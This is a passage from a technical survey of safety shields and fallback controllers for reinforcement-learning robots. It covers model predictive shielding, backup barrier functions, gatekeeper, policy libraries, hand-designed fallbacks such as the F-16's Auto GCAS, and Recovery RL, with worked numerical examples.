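2. It simulates the backup policy from x′. The state passes as soon as the simulation reaches the invariant set. It fails if the simulation breaks a constraint or N steps run out.
3. If x′ passes, the robot executes the agent's action. Otherwise, it executes the backup policy's action for the current state.

The running time is proportional to N. Bastani adds that it is safe to limit the check's time and treat a timeout as a failure.

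The safety proof is an induction like the one for stored stopping plans. The robot starts in the invariant set, and the agent may act only if the next state is recoverable. Otherwise, the backup policy moves the robot one step along a trajectory known to end in the invariant set. Its action is therefore safe whether the current check fails or is late. However, MPS doesn't store a plan, because the backup policy calculates its action from the current state, and this calculation must also finish on time.

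Bastani's backup policy combines a recovery policy, which tries to bring the robot to rest in a safe position, with an equilibrium policy, which keeps it there. With the equilibrium policy alone, a robot whose invariant set contains only rest states could never move. The recovery policy can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, without a safety proof of its own. If it performs poorly, more simulations fail and the agent has less freedom, but the robot stays safe because the combined backup policy is proven safe from every state that passes the check.

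Some resting positions are unstable. A cart that balances a pole can stand still only if the pole is exactly upright, and the slightest push tips the pole over. For such systems, Bastani uses a linear quadratic regulator as the equilibrium policy. Designing the regulator also produces a function V(x) = xᵀPx, which measures how far the system is from rest. If V never increases under the regulator inside the region V(x) ≤ ε, the regulator keeps the system in that region. An optimiser looks for the largest ε for which it can prove that V never increases. It writes this condition as a polynomial that must not be negative and tries to express it as a sum of squares. The cart behaves the same everywhere on its track, so one computation covers every position.

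In the experiment, the cart had to move right at a target speed while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians (8.6 degrees) of upright. Bastani trained the policy on runs of 200 steps, set N to 100 and estimated results from 100 random runs. Over 200 steps, the policy was perfectly safe even without the shield, and the shield reduced the distance travelled. Over 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy's safety score fell to almost zero, while the shielded policy still scored 100%. A version without the recovery policy was also safe but barely moved.

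The near-zero score is puzzling because Bastani defines it as the share of visited states that are safe. A policy that is safe for the first 200 of 1,000 steps should score at least 20%. The reported figure may instead be the share of whole runs that were safe. Either way, the longer task exposed a failure that the original test had missed, which shows the advantage of testing safety during operation.

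*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Online Shielding* (Bastani, 2019), an earlier version of the work, also tests the shield on a simulated bicycle among randomly placed obstacles and reports that the shield kept it safe too. The bicycle is the better test of handling unfamiliar surroundings, because a region computed in advance would have to cover every arrangement of obstacles.

### Correcting the action with a barrier function

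MPS either accepts the agent's action or discards it. Backup control barrier functions use the same simulation to correct the action. A barrier function h is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. The controller enforces

ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system can approach the edge quickly while it is far away, but it must slow its approach as it gets closer and cannot cross.

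A suitable h is hard to find for a machine with limited motors. The rover's distance to the obstacle, for example, does not work because it does not show whether the rover can still stop. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* explains how the backup method constructs h by simulating the backup policy for a fixed time. h is the smallest safety margin along the simulated trajectory, including the margin by which the trajectory's end lies inside the invariant set. The states with h ≥ 0 are then exactly the recoverable ones.

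To use the condition, the computer must know how the agent's action affects h. The action changes the state from which the backup policy would start, which in turn shifts the whole simulated trajectory. The computer therefore also calculates the *sensitivity* of each simulated state x_τ to the current state x, a matrix of derivatives ∂x_τ/∂x. In a model of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action, the margin m at that point changes at the rate

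∇m(x_τ) · (∂x_τ/∂x) · (f(x) + g(x)u).

This expression is linear in u, so each simulated point gives one linear inequality. Finding the action closest to the agent's that satisfies all of these inequalities is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that solvers usually handle quickly. The sensitivities add computation, however, because each one is a matrix, with 144 entries for a drone with 12 state variables.

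The rover comes closest to the obstacle where it stops, so it needs only one inequality. Under full braking, it stops with a margin of h = d − v²/8. At 2 m/s with acceleration a, this margin changes at a rate of −2 − 0.5a. With α(h) = 5h, the condition becomes a ≤ 10d − 9. At 0.9 m the rover may hold its speed, at 0.7 m it must brake at 2 m/s² or more, and at 0.5 m it must brake fully. The barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently than MPS, which would let the rover hold its speed at 0.7 m and then brake fully from 0.5 m.

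In this method, the robot normally executes the solution of the quadratic program rather than the backup policy. If the solver misses its deadline, the backup policy can take over because the robot is still in a recoverable state. The theory assumes continuous control and checks every point of the trajectory, but a real computer holds each action for a period and checks a finite number of points. A practical version needs extra margin to account for both differences.

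### Searching for a later switch

Like the stored stopping plans, both methods test whether the fallback could take over almost immediately, so they can stop a rover even when it is about to steer around a narrow post. If the fallback took over a second later, the rover might already be past the post with plenty of room to stop.

The *gatekeeper* method, from the University of Michigan, searches for such a later switching time. It simulates the agent's policy for a time T_S, then the backup policy until the system reaches the invariant set. It tries values of T_S from the longest down to zero and stops at the first that gives a safe trajectory. With a limit of one second and steps of 0.1 s, this takes up to 11 simulations, which can run in parallel. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* shows that MPS is the special case in which T_S can only be one control period. So if gatekeeper includes one period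 among the times it tries, it leaves the agent in control in every state where MPS does.

With this extra freedom, the robot cannot always brake immediately when it misses a deadline. Halfway around the post, immediate braking could cause a collision. In that case, the rover must complete the turn before braking, as in the trajectory it has already verified. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) handles this by keeping the last verified trajectory whenever the search finds no new one. The computer must store either that trajectory or the policy and switching time that generate it.

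| Method | What the computer looks for | Safe response to a missed deadline |
|---|---|---|
| MPS | Whether the backup policy can take over after one period | Run the backup policy |
| Backup barrier function | The closest action that satisfies the inequalities | Run the backup policy |
| gatekeeper | The longest time for which the agent can keep control | Continue the last verified trajectory |

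In the last case, the agent's policy is part of the emergency plan. If the policy is a large neural network that sometimes responds late, the robot cannot rely on it to finish the turn. Storing the simulated trajectory and following it with a simple tracking controller would solve this, as long as the safety margins allow for tracking error.

The 2025 version also lets the designer rank verified trajectories by other criteria, such as energy use, instead of by how long the agent stays in control.

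### Safe for a few seconds or indefinitely

The simulations described so far must end in an invariant set, but it can be hard to find a set that will stay safe in a building full of moving people or on a road that may be icy. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) therefore drops this requirement. It reserves the term *backup policy* for a policy that reaches a known invariant set and stays there, and uses *fallback policy* for one that only has to satisfy the constraints for a fixed time T in simulation.

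A check that looks only a limited time ahead can pass even when a collision will follow. Suppose a robot that can drive at 2.85 m/s flees down a hospital corridor from a stretcher moving at 3.0 m/s, the speeds in one of the paper's simulations. The gap shrinks by 0.15 m every second. If the check looks 7.2 s ahead, as in the paper, fleeing passes while the gap is more than 1.08 m. If the stretcher starts 1.5 m behind and the last open doorway is 5 m ahead, the robot drives past the doorway in less than two seconds, while fleeing still passes the check. The check begins to fail about one second later, when the robot has no doorway left to escape through. The stretcher hits it ten seconds after the start.

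Every check was correct about the next 7.2 seconds, but the robot failed because having a safe manoeuvre now does not guarantee having one later. If the simulation had been required to end in a place where the robot could safely stay, such as a room off the corridor, the computer would have rejected fleeing and steered the robot through the doorway.

Kim and colleagues reduce this risk by simulating many fallback policies in parallel, such as braking, moving in different directions or entering a nearby room. They also simulate the agent's own policy, so the check can pass when continuing with that policy is safe. Each policy that passes produces an inequality that the action must satisfy, much as in the previous method. The controller picks the policy whose inequality permits the largest range of actions, then solves one quadratic program to find the permitted action closest to the agent's.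 If no policy passes, it executes the one with the largest margin, without a guarantee of safety.

A theorem gives a condition for the library to be large enough. Suppose some manoeuvre would keep the robot at least 30 cm from every obstacle, and the library always contains a policy whose trajectory stays within 20 cm of that manoeuvre's trajectory. That policy then keeps the robot at least 10 cm from every obstacle. This guarantee again covers only the simulated time. It holds indefinitely if every policy in the library is a true backup policy, each produces a valid barrier function, and the dynamics and constraints do not change.

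The researchers compared the methods in simulation, with 100 runs per test. One version used the same library but chose the policy that required the smallest immediate correction.

| Failed runs | Library | Library, smallest correction | Backup barrier function | gatekeeper | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital corridor | 14% | 99% | 100% | 86% | 96% |
| Road with black ice | 0% | 34% | 34% | 76% | 73% |
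| Drone in a warehouse, linear model | 0% | 82% | 74% | 68% | 77% |
| Drone among moving spheres, nonlinear model | 0% | 16% | 15% | 100% | 100% |

The hospital figures include runs that timed out. On the icy road, the last three methods had a choice of three single fallbacks, and the table gives each method's best result.

The comparison with single fallbacks is somewhat unfair, since the fallbacks were deliberately unsuitable for the tests. In the hospital, for example, the fallback was to retrace the robot's route, but the stretchers were faster than the robot. The high failure rates do not contradict the proofs behind those methods, which assume a valid backup policy, but they show how much depends on that assumption. The comparison between the two library versions is more informative, because both had the same manoeuvres available. Choosing the smallest correction often delayed an escape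 until it was too late.

The library can also grow without a proportional increase in computing time. In the warehouse, expanding it from 6 to 66 policies raised the average time per step from 13.5 to 23.4 ms and lowered the failure rate from 8% to zero. With no failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could still be around 3%.

All these times are averages. On a real drone with 20 policies, the onboard computer took about 32 ms on average and sent commands every 50 ms, but Kim and colleagues do not give the slowest time. If one result is late, the drone could continue with the last policy that passed. The simulation checked that policy for 1.5 s, which would cover up to 30 command periods as long as the obstacles moved as predicted. The obstacles in these flights were virtual. In a separate test, a small rover drove among three real pedestrians for three minutes.

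### Choosing a better safe action

A shield that always switches to the same fallback can leave the agent stuck. If someone moves a shelf into a robot's usual route, the robot may keep trying to drive through the shelf, and the shield may keep stopping the robot. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, by Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, addresses this problem for tasks with a finite number of states and actions.

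In Q-learning, the agent keeps a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the future return from taking action a in state s, and normally picks the action with the highest value. Dyna-Q also updates the table with simulated experience from a model of its surroundings. The predictive shield checks whether the agent's policy would stay within the region covered by a proven fallback controller for the next N steps. If so, the agent acts as usual. If not, the program copies the part of the table that covers nearby states and retrains the copy in simulation, with the shield active. The agent then uses the new values to choose an action, which the shield checks once more before the robot executes it.

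Suppose driving forward has a value of 8 and turning has a value of 6. The shelf now blocks the way forward, and the shield replaces that action with waiting, at a reward of −1. Each simulated attempt to drive forward updates its value by the usual rule,

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where α is now the learning rate and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the value falls from 8 to 7.1, then to about 6.2 and 5.4. After three simulated attempts, the agent prefers to turn. It has learned this without driving up to the shelf again and again.

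The safety proof depends only on the final check and the fallback controller, so the amount of simulated training affects performance but not safety. If a deadline is near, the program could stop training, check the best action found so far, and use the fallback if that action fails. Only the check and the fallback would need a proven maximum running time.

Jin and colleagues found in grid-world experiments that even a short prediction horizon can identify the best route. They argue that the new values converge to the best possible under the shield if the model is complete, the horizon covers every reachable state, the learning parameters are suitable and the environment does not change. If the environment does change, the simulation cannot predict which actions the shield will block later, so the agent may choose a poor route. The final check still keeps the agent safe if the fallback controller's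 proof covers those changes.

The method uses one model for simulated training and another for checking safety. The training model can be wrong about rewards or likely outcomes without endangering the robot, but the safety model must include every transition that can really happen, as any hard guarantee requires.

### When the simulation is wrong

A single simulated trajectory includes no margin for disturbances such as slopes. At 2 m/s, a rover 0.55 m from the obstacle can stop in time on level ground, but on the downhill slope from the earlier examples it needs 0.57 m to stop.

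Errors also grow with the length of the simulation. An unmodelled acceleration of 0.5 m/s² shifts the rover by 9 cm in 0.6 s, the time MPS simulates to cover one period and a full stop. Over 2 s, the shift is 1 m. gatekeeper's longer predictions give the agent more freedom but need larger margins, unless feedback control keeps the rover close to its planned path. With backup barrier functions, an incorrect model gives incorrect sensitivities as well as an incorrect trajectory. In the black-ice test, friction fell to a quarter of its normal value, quadrupling the shortest possible stopping distance, so a braking manoeuvre verified for a dry road was no longer a valid backup.

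One remedy is to simulate a set of possible trajectories. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) surround the backup trajectory with a tube and estimate its width from random simulations. This guarantees safety with high probability when the model and the distribution of disturbances are known. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani and Li also use random simulations to test whether the backup policy is safe.

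Sampling becomes slow when the permitted risk is small. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 simulations without a failure. Most robots have time to run far fewer in each control period.

Goodall and Belardinelli avoid sampling in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*. Their agent learns the system's dynamics from experience. A Gaussian process, a statistical model, predicts how each state variable will change and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The uncertainty is typically smaller near situations the agent has already experienced.

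The shield simulates the agent's action for one step, then the backup policy for up to N steps. At every step, it calculates the mean and covariance of the possible states. It accepts the agent's action if the system stays within its constraints and returns to the invariant set with probability at least 1 − εₜ. The computing time grows roughly in proportion to N. Sampling the possible states instead would multiply that time by the number of samples.

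Since the tolerances εₜ add up over the run, 200 steps at 0.0001 each give at least a 98% chance of staying safe throughout. An endless run needs tolerances that shrink over time. In one sequence from the paper, the tolerance after 1,000 steps is about a million times smaller than at the start. The shield would become extremely cautious unless the model's uncertainty shrank just as quickly.

The theorem also assumes that the backup policy already has a proven invariant set, which requires substantial knowledge of a system whose dynamics are supposed to be unknown. Goodall and Belardinelli use a linear quadratic regulator and compute its invariant set with zonotopes before training starts. The predicted probabilities must be accurate too. After one step, the possible states generally no longer follow a normal distribution, but the program approximates them with a normal distribution that has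 the same mean and covariance. This makes the calculation fast but may misjudge the rare outcomes that determine whether a tolerance of one in 10,000 is met.

In the full version of the paper, the shielded agent remained safe in all reported runs of two cart-pole tasks, for which the theorem promises at least 98%. On the easier task, it also achieved the same return of 200 as MPS. The second task shows the cost:

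| Method on the second cart-pole task | Average return | Share of safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process shield | 30.7 | 100% |
| MPS | 43.2 | 100% |
| Dynamic MPS, a later extension | 65.1 | 100% |
| Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) | 152.0 | 98% |
| PPO with a safety penalty | 171.0 | 81% |

CPO and the penalty method build safety into training but do not check individual actions. CPO was safe in 98% of runs and earned about five times as much reward as the Gaussian-process shield, so proving safety greatly reduced reward here. MPS starts with a known model, which may explain part of its advantage over the Gaussian-process shield.

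Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the shield's performance depends critically on the backup controller and the size of its invariant set. For complex machines whose motion involves contact with the ground, a linear controller may be safe only very close to rest. Even with a perfect simulation, the shield would then reject most of the agent's proposed actions, because the fallback could not recover from them.

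## Fallback controllers designed by engineers

An engineer who designs a fallback by hand can choose a manoeuvre simple enough to analyse, such as braking, circling or hovering. The fallback needs an action for every recoverable state, a known maximum computing time, a safe end state, a margin for disturbances and sensor errors, and a recoverable region large enough to work in.

Suppose the rover's fallback looks up its braking command in a table that ends at 2 m/s, and the rover is moving at 2.2 m/s. The lookup returns nothing, and the motors may repeat their last command, which could have been to accelerate.

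The fallback controller's maximum computing time matters because the switching condition has to allow for the fallback's delay, as it does in SOTER. If the delay has no known limit, the designer doesn't know how much time to allow.

A fallback that doesn't end in a safe state only delays the accident. If the rover stops 4 cm uphill of the obstacle, on a slope that would accelerate it at 0.5 m/s², and then releases its brakes, it hits the obstacle 0.4 s later.

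The same slope lengthens the stopping distance to 0.57 m. If the distance sensor can also read 5 cm too high, the rover has to start braking at a reading of 0.62 m. If it waits for a reading of 0.5 m, it hits the obstacle at up to 0.9 m/s.

A rover that can brake at only 0.5 m/s² can still be safe, but it must drive slowly. With an obstacle 1 m away, it can go no faster than 1 m/s, compared with 2.8 m/s for a rover with full brakes.

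### Four designs

The simplest fallback gives the same command in every state. Hobbs and colleagues analyse a spacecraft drifting towards an object, with full thrust away from the object as its fallback. With a thrust of 1 m/s², it can stop from any speed up to √(2D) m/s at a distance of D metres. No controller with the same thrust could stop from a higher speed at that distance, so this command has the largest possible recoverable region. But unlike a rover's brakes, the thruster keeps pushing after the spacecraft comes to rest. If nothing switches it off, the spacecraft accelerates backwards until it runs out of fuel or hits something else.

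A machine that has to stay near a target needs more than a fixed command. For example, a cart on a rail has position x₁ in metres from a marker and velocity x₂ in m/s. Both must stay between −1 and 1, and the motor can accelerate the cart by at most 1 m/s² in either direction. The linear feedback law u = −x₁ − x₂ pushes the cart back towards the marker and slows it down.

To find an invariant set for this law, Hobbs and colleagues use the function

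V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂².

Under the feedback law, V changes at a rate of −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at rest on the marker. V therefore keeps falling, and a cart that starts inside the ellipse V ≤ 1 never leaves it. The ellipse extends to 0.92 m and 0.96 m/s, within both limits. Checking whether a state lies inside takes a few multiplications:

| Position and velocity | V | Command from the feedback law | Result |
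|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m, 0.4 m/s | 0.52 | −0.9 m/s² | inside |
| 0.6 m, 0.6 m/s | 0.90 | −1.2 m/s² | inside, but the motor is too weak |
| 0.8 m, 0.5 m/s | 1.12 | −1.3 m/s² | outside, though full braking stops the cart at 0.93 m |
| 0.9 m, 0.9 m/s | 2.03 | −1.8 m/s² | outside, and even full braking stops the cart only at 1.3 m |

The proof assumes that the motor can deliver any acceleration the control law commands, but at the 0.6 m state the motor cannot. To keep every command within 1 m/s², the designer has to shrink the ellipse to V ≤ 0.62. In this example, V also falls throughout the larger ellipse when the motor is at its limit, but proving this takes a separate calculation, and the result does not hold for every machine.

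The ellipse test can reject recoverable states, such as the one at 0.8 m. The larger ellipse covers about 75% of the states from which some controller could keep the cart within its limits, and the smaller one about 47%. Disturbances and sensor errors reduce the usable region further. The smaller ellipse remains invariant as long as no push exceeds about 0.3 m/s², so it can't be used to prove that the cart stays within its limits on the slope of 0.5 m/s². If the sensors can be wrong by 5 cm and 5 cm/s, a cart that appears to be at 0.5 m and 0.4 m/s may have a true V of 0.64, which is outside the ellipse.

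The designer can instead account for disturbances when computing the set. Every state in a robust invariant set has at least one permitted action that keeps the next state inside the set under every disturbance the model allows. To find such a set, the software starts with all states that satisfy the constraints, removes those that have no such action, and repeats until there are none left to remove. The resulting set is usually larger than an ellipse because its shape can follow the constraints, but according to Hobbs and colleagues, these methods typically need a linear model and a convex set, meaning one without dents or holes.

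The set alone is enough to check the agent's actions, but a fallback controller must also choose an action. For a linear model, the designer can store a suitable action for each corner of the set. Any state inside the set is a weighted average of the corners, and the same weighted average of the stored actions keeps the machine inside. To make the lookup fast, the designer can divide the set into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, in advance. However, the set can have a very large number of corners if the machine has many state variables.

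The Hamilton-Jacobi controller assumes the worst possible disturbance at all times. Before operation, the software computes a value for each state: the largest safety margin that any controller could guarantee to maintain from that state onward. During operation, the fallback picks the action that raises this value fastest or lets it fall most slowly.

On level ground, the rover's value is the same stopping margin that served as its barrier function. Only full braking keeps this margin constant, so the controller applies a = −4 m/s². It brakes just as hard when the obstacle is 10 m away, because it optimizes only safety, not comfort or progress. For most vehicles, it similarly runs every motor at one limit or the other. Once the rover has stopped, its value no longer depends on the acceleration, so the designer has to add a rule that keeps the brakes on.

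| Fallback | Computed in advance | Computed in each control period | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed action | Its recoverable region, if a formula exists | Nothing | Every state in that region, if the manoeuvre ends safely |
| Linear feedback | Gains and an ellipse | A few multiplications | States in the ellipse, while the linear model and motor limits hold |
| Robust invariant set with stored actions | The set and an action for each corner | A lookup and a weighted average | States in the set, for all modelled disturbances |
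| Hamilton-Jacobi | A value for every grid point | A lookup of how the value changes nearby | The largest region any controller can achieve, apart from grid errors |

The Hamilton-Jacobi design gives the agent the most freedom but is practical only for machines with few state variables. For the rover and the drifting spacecraft, a fixed action gives the same region with almost no effort, so it makes sense to look for a fixed action first.

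### Doing nothing, and machines that cannot stop

Many programs represent "no action" by a vector of zeros, as Krasowski and colleagues mention, but this can be an unsafe fallback because its effect depends on the machine. A rover moving towards an obstacle at 2 m/s keeps moving at that speed if it receives zero acceleration. A quadrotor that receives zero thrust falls 1.2 m in half a second. If a designer has rescaled the thrust so that −1 means off and 1 means full power, zero means half power, and the quadrotor may shoot upwards.

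A zero action is safe only if the machine is in an invariant set of its uncontrolled motion. Hobbs and colleagues give an example from orbit, where a small spacecraft inspects a larger one. If its relative position and velocity have the right proportions, it circles the target on a closed ellipse without using its thrusters. With their orbital data, a spacecraft 1 km ahead of its target has to move at about 0.5 m/s at right angles to the line between them. It then passes the target at a distance of 500 m on each side and returns to its starting point after about 102 minutes. At the wrong velocity, it can drift away or collide if the thrusters stay off. The fallback therefore first steers the spacecraft onto a safe ellipse, where it can leave its thrusters off.

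A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its fallback usually ends by circling. Hobbs and colleagues work out the safe region for a vehicle that moves at constant speed near a boundary and always turns left in an emergency. At 20 m/s and a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², the turning radius is 80 m. An aircraft flying straight at the boundary needs 80 m of room. One flying parallel to the boundary, with the boundary on its left, needs 160 m because it first turns towards it. With the boundary on its right, it needs no room. Allowing the fallback to turn right as well removes the 160 m case.

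Wind can invalidate this proof. One circle takes 25 s, so a steady wind of 5 m/s carries the aircraft about 125 m downwind per lap unless the autopilot corrects for it. Circling is also safe only until the fuel runs low, and the fallback must leave enough to land.

In *Safe, Aggressive Quadrotor Flight via Reachability-based Trajectory Design*, Kousik, Holmes and Vasudevan (2019) end each of a quadrotor's plans in a stationary hover because it can land vertically from there. Each plan lasts 3 s. The quadrotor reaches its chosen speed after 1 s and spends the remaining 2 s slowing down. Stopping from the top speed of 5 m/s takes 5 m, with a peak deceleration of 3.75 m/s². As in other versions of RTD, the quadrotor completes its current plan if the planner doesn't find a new one within the time limit, which is 0.75 s here.

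In simulation, the quadrotor flew through 500 random cluttered environments without a crash, which suggests a true crash rate below about 0.6% in similar environments. However, the simulated rotors responded instantly, and the researchers did not test for differences between their model and a real quadrotor. The hover needs a working position estimate and a charged battery, and a vertical landing needs suitable ground underneath.

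### A fallback for fighter pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) of the F-16 fighter is an engineer-designed fallback with a long operating record. Here the unverified controller is the pilot, who can lose consciousness in a tight turn or become disoriented. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that 75% of F-16 pilot fatalities result from flying the aircraft into the ground.

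The system continually predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery began immediately, and compares it with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the jet will clear the terrain. In a 45-degree dive at 400 knots, the jet loses about 300 m of height during the pull-up alone, plus almost 150 m for every second of delay.

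If the system acts too early, it interferes with deliberate low flying. The developers therefore had to find out how late an alert pilot would pull up. In a 1995 study described by Hobbs and colleagues, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 s before the last possible moment. In the 45-degree dive, this is about 220 m of height.

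Preventing collisions was Auto GCAS's third priority, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. By design, it does not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, when the jet is too slow, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. At low speed, for example, a hard pull could make the jet uncontrollable. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. Interfering with pilots could reduce safety, since one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off and lose its protection.

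In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that tests completed in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights, without a failure. If these recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate is probably below 0.2%. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014, while Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this type. The saves are strong evidence that the manoeuvre works in real emergencies, but confirming the 98%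 would also require a count of the crashes that the system failed to prevent.

The fallback can still fail if the equipment it relies on fails. After an F-16V without Auto GCAS crashed into the sea off Taiwan in January 2026, a former instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) warned against blaming the missing system. He said it could not have acted if the mission computer, which supplies its data, had failed. Bad data can also make a working recovery program dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a faulty navigation system could cause it to roll the jet upside down and pull towards the ground, so Auto GCAS runs integrity tests on its hardware and software.

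### The costs of an emergency manoeuvre

Hard braking can shift the danger to the driver behind. Suppose a car on a motorway brakes from 30 m/s at 8 m/s², and the driver behind, travelling at the same speed, brakes at the same rate after a reaction time of 1.5 s. The second driver needs a gap of at least 45 m to avoid a collision. If the first car brakes at only 3 m/s² and the second still brakes at 8 m/s², a gap of about 5.5 m is enough. However, the first car then needs 150 m to stop instead of 56 m, so it has to start braking 94 m earlier. In either case, it stops in a traffic lane, where an inattentive driver may hit it. Stopping on the hard shoulder would be better, but the fallback would then have to steer and change lanes, which makes it harder to verify.

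Hobbs and colleagues note that sudden changes of command can also wear the motors, interrupt on-board equipment and make the ride unpleasant for passengers. Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, cite a pacemaker whose two controllers set the heart rate to 65 and 120 beats per minute. An abrupt switch between them can make the patient dizzy. A gentle fallback takes longer. The cart's linear feedback law takes about nine seconds to reduce a deviation to 1%, and the agent may have to wait for much of that time.

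One option is for the rover to start braking gently, at 2 m/s², when it is 1 m from the obstacle, and to keep full braking in reserve. The gentle manoeuvre then needs no safety proof, since the rover can still brake fully if the slope is steeper than expected or the gentle controller fails. The decision module only has to keep the rover in the recoverable region of full braking. The drawback is that the rover slows down more often than necessary.

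Having several emergency manoeuvres to choose from can also reduce the number of interventions. The F-16's system for avoiding the ground has only one, but a related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine. A common rule is to wait until only one manoeuvre still works and then execute it. This gives the pilot or agent as much freedom as possible, but it leaves no alternative if that manoeuvre fails.

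Fallbacks for different dangers can also conflict. An aircraft may have to climb to avoid the ground while another aircraft is directly above it. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems that deal with the most urgent danger first, which keeps each program simple but may take the aircraft across a less important boundary, such as the edge of its permitted airspace. A combined system can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it takes more work to develop and verify.

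Blending the agent's command with the fallback's avoids a sudden switch between the two. Ramakrishna and colleagues tested this on a small remote-controlled car. A neural network steered from camera images, a conventional lane-following program served as the safer controller, and a reinforcement learning program adjusted the weight given to each during the drive. The blended controller left the track 60% less often than the neural network alone.

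The researchers recommend blending only where occasional violations are tolerable, as on their indoor track. Averaging the commands loses the safety guarantee, but a designer can restore it by checking the blended command before the machine executes it. For example, when the rover is 0.6 m from the obstacle, the agent may command a constant speed of 2 m/s while the fallback commands braking at 4 m/s². Any blend that gives the fallback a weight of at least 0.48 passes the safety check. If no blend passes in time, the rover has to use the fallback's command at full strength, so it may still stop suddenly.

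## Fallback policies learned from demonstrations and recovery data

Braking, circling and hovering work as fallbacks because engineers have good models of cars and aircraft and know where these machines can safely stop or wait. In many robot-arm tasks, it is hard to predict exactly how a cable will bend or when a leaning block will fall, and stopping may not help. An arm that freezes while pressing a plug against the wrong part of a circuit board may keep pressing. If it freezes halfway through pulling the middle block out of a stack, the top block may fall anyway. The robot has to undo the contact carefully, and people can often demonstrate how to do this more easily than they can write a control law.

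A recovery policy learned from such data suits tight deadlines because it needs the same amount of computation in every state. A neural network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and six outputs needs about 72,000 multiplications to choose an action, which takes an ordinary processor well under a millisecond. Camera images require a larger network, but its workload is also fixed. The robot therefore has a fallback action ready at every step, although the action is not proven safe.

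### Recovery RL

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known early method. In one of its simulated tasks, a robot has to lift a red block out from among other blocks without tipping any of them by 15 degrees or more. Before the agent starts learning, the researchers collect examples of violations by using a simple controller to guide the gripper towards the red block, with random noise near the block to make accidents likely. Of the 20,000 recorded steps, 363 contain a violation.

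These recordings train a safety critic, a neural network Q(s, a) that estimates the discounted probability of a future violation after action a in state s. For each recorded step, training moves the estimate towards the target

y = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)].

Here c is 1 if state s is itself a violation and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, and E averages over the actions a′ that the robot's controller might take in s′. The discount factor γ now applies to violations instead of rewards. The training error is ½(Q(s, a) − y)².

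Suppose the gripper brushes against a block without tipping it, so c = 0, and the critic's average estimate for the next step is 0.6. With γ = 0.85, a value the researchers used for this task, the target is 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51. If the current estimate is 0.20, the training error is ½ × 0.31², or about 0.048. An update that closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and the target raises the estimate to 0.231.

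The recovery policy takes over whenever the estimate for the agent's action exceeds the threshold of 0.35 used in this setting. In the example, the estimate passes the threshold after seven updates if the target stays the same.

The discount limits how early the recovery policy can take over. A violation that is certain to happen in six steps has a value of 0.85⁶, or 0.38, and one in seven steps has a value of 0.32. With a threshold of 0.35, the recovery policy would therefore take over no more than six steps before a certain violation, even with a perfect critic. An estimate of 0.35 could also mean a 41% chance of a violation at the next step.

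Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk for the combined controller, including the recovery policy. The method hands over control when a violation is likely even with the recovery policy available, so the threshold has to be low enough to leave the recovery policy time to prevent it. Model predictive shielding hands over control while the fallback can still bring the robot to safety.

Thananjeyan and colleagues built two kinds of recovery policy. One is a single network trained to choose actions with a low estimated risk, and the other learns a model of the robot's motion and searches for a low-risk sequence of actions. In the block task, the search tries 400 sequences of 15 actions in each of five rounds, which takes at least 30,000 predictions per decision. Only the planning version performed well in the two block tasks, possibly because planning compensates for errors in the critic's risk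 estimates. It is also much slower, which makes it harder to use on a robot with a short control period.

The researchers compared Recovery RL with five earlier safe-learning algorithms in six simulated tasks, scoring each algorithm by its ratio of successes to violations after adding one to both counts. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best algorithm. On a real surgical robot that had to steer around obstacles using camera images, its ratio was about three times that of the next best, based on three runs per algorithm. The ratio can hide differences in safety, because 99 successes with nine violations and nine successes with none both score 10. The separate counts show that Recovery RL was also among the safest algorithms in every simulated task.

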